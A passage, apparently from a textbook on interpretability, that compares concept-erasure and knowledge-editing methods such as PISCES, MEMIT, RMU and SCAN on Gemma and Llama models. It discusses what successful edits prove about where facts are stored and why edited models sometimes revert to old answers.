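They then edit the columns that contain a large amount of a target feature f. In each of these columns, they replace f's entry in m with −μM_f, where M_f is the largest amount of f in any column and μ sets the strength of the edit. They decode the result into a new column and put it back in the model. A neuron that promotes both Harry Potter and baseball could then stop promoting Harry Potter but still promote baseball. They leave the other columns unchanged because each reconstruction introduces a small error.

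PISCES erases whole concepts, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats as a different task from editing facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. To check whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned the edited models on text about each concept, with the answers to the test questions removed. If accuracy recovers, some of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

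| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, MEMIT | 16 | 38 | 52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, RMU | 22 | 77 | 79 |
| Gemma-2 2B, PISCES | 14 | 84 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MEMIT | 25 | 59 | 101 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RMU | 8 | 87 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, PISCES | 8 | 88 | 65 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU looked equally good until the retraining, which restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. PISCES resisted better, but accuracy still recovered to about two thirds of its original level. In Gemma, MEMIT was as resistant as PISCES but did much more damage to knowledge of similar topics.

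The results also depended on the dictionary. PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which had none. Rare facts would be even harder to edit if the dictionary had no feature for them.

### What a successful edit proves

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited units stored the fact. Suppose several layers together add 6 points to the logit of "Seattle". An edit in another layer that adds 10 points to the logit of "Rome" changes the answer without removing those 6 points.

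A successful edit is weaker evidence that a unit stores a fact when edits also succeed often at units that don't. If edits work 98% of the time at units that store the fact and 96% of the time at units that don't, a success multiplies the odds that the edited unit stores the fact by only 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02.

Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied attention heads and truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, a model derived from Llama. They used a linear probe to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. Adding a direction calculated from the heads' activations worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which seemed to confirm the choice. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the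 edits matched fine-tuning the whole model. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than recalling a fact, but the same concern applies whenever an experimenter optimises an edit for the desired output.

SCAN trains its decoder vectors to produce the new answer. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the same training works on other features active at the same token, so SCAN's perfect reliability is weak evidence that it found the units that held the old fact. FeatureEdit and PISCES derive their weight changes from the dictionary and tune only a few settings, so their successes are more informative. FeatureEdit still needs a control that removes the same number of weights using random features.

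Edited models can also revert to the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put text that mentioned the old answer before the prompt, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" after an edit that replaced Biden. In Llama 3 8B, the old answer returned in 38% to 62% of cases after editing with ROME and in 35% to 73% with AlphaEdit, depending on the type of text. These figures don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected cases where it occurred.

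Xie and colleagues traced the reversals largely to attention heads in later layers, which added the old answer at the end of the prompt. One would expect this if an edit to the MLPs had left another route to the fact intact. But the added text contained the old answer, so the heads may have partly copied it from there.

An edit is better evidence when the analysis predicts which weights to change and what else the edit should change. For example, if a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first retrieving the state, an edit that moves Dallas to California should also change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". An edit that only makes "California" more likely after "Dallas is in the state of" might leave the capital unchanged. A failure to change the capital would be harder to interpret than a success, because the model may also have memorised the answer directly.

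FeatureEdit and SCAN were tested on rewordings but not on implied facts like these. PrivacyParaRel could be used for a simple test of this kind, since each home address includes a city. If a model has lost Casey Thompson's address, it shouldn't be able to name the city where Thompson lives.
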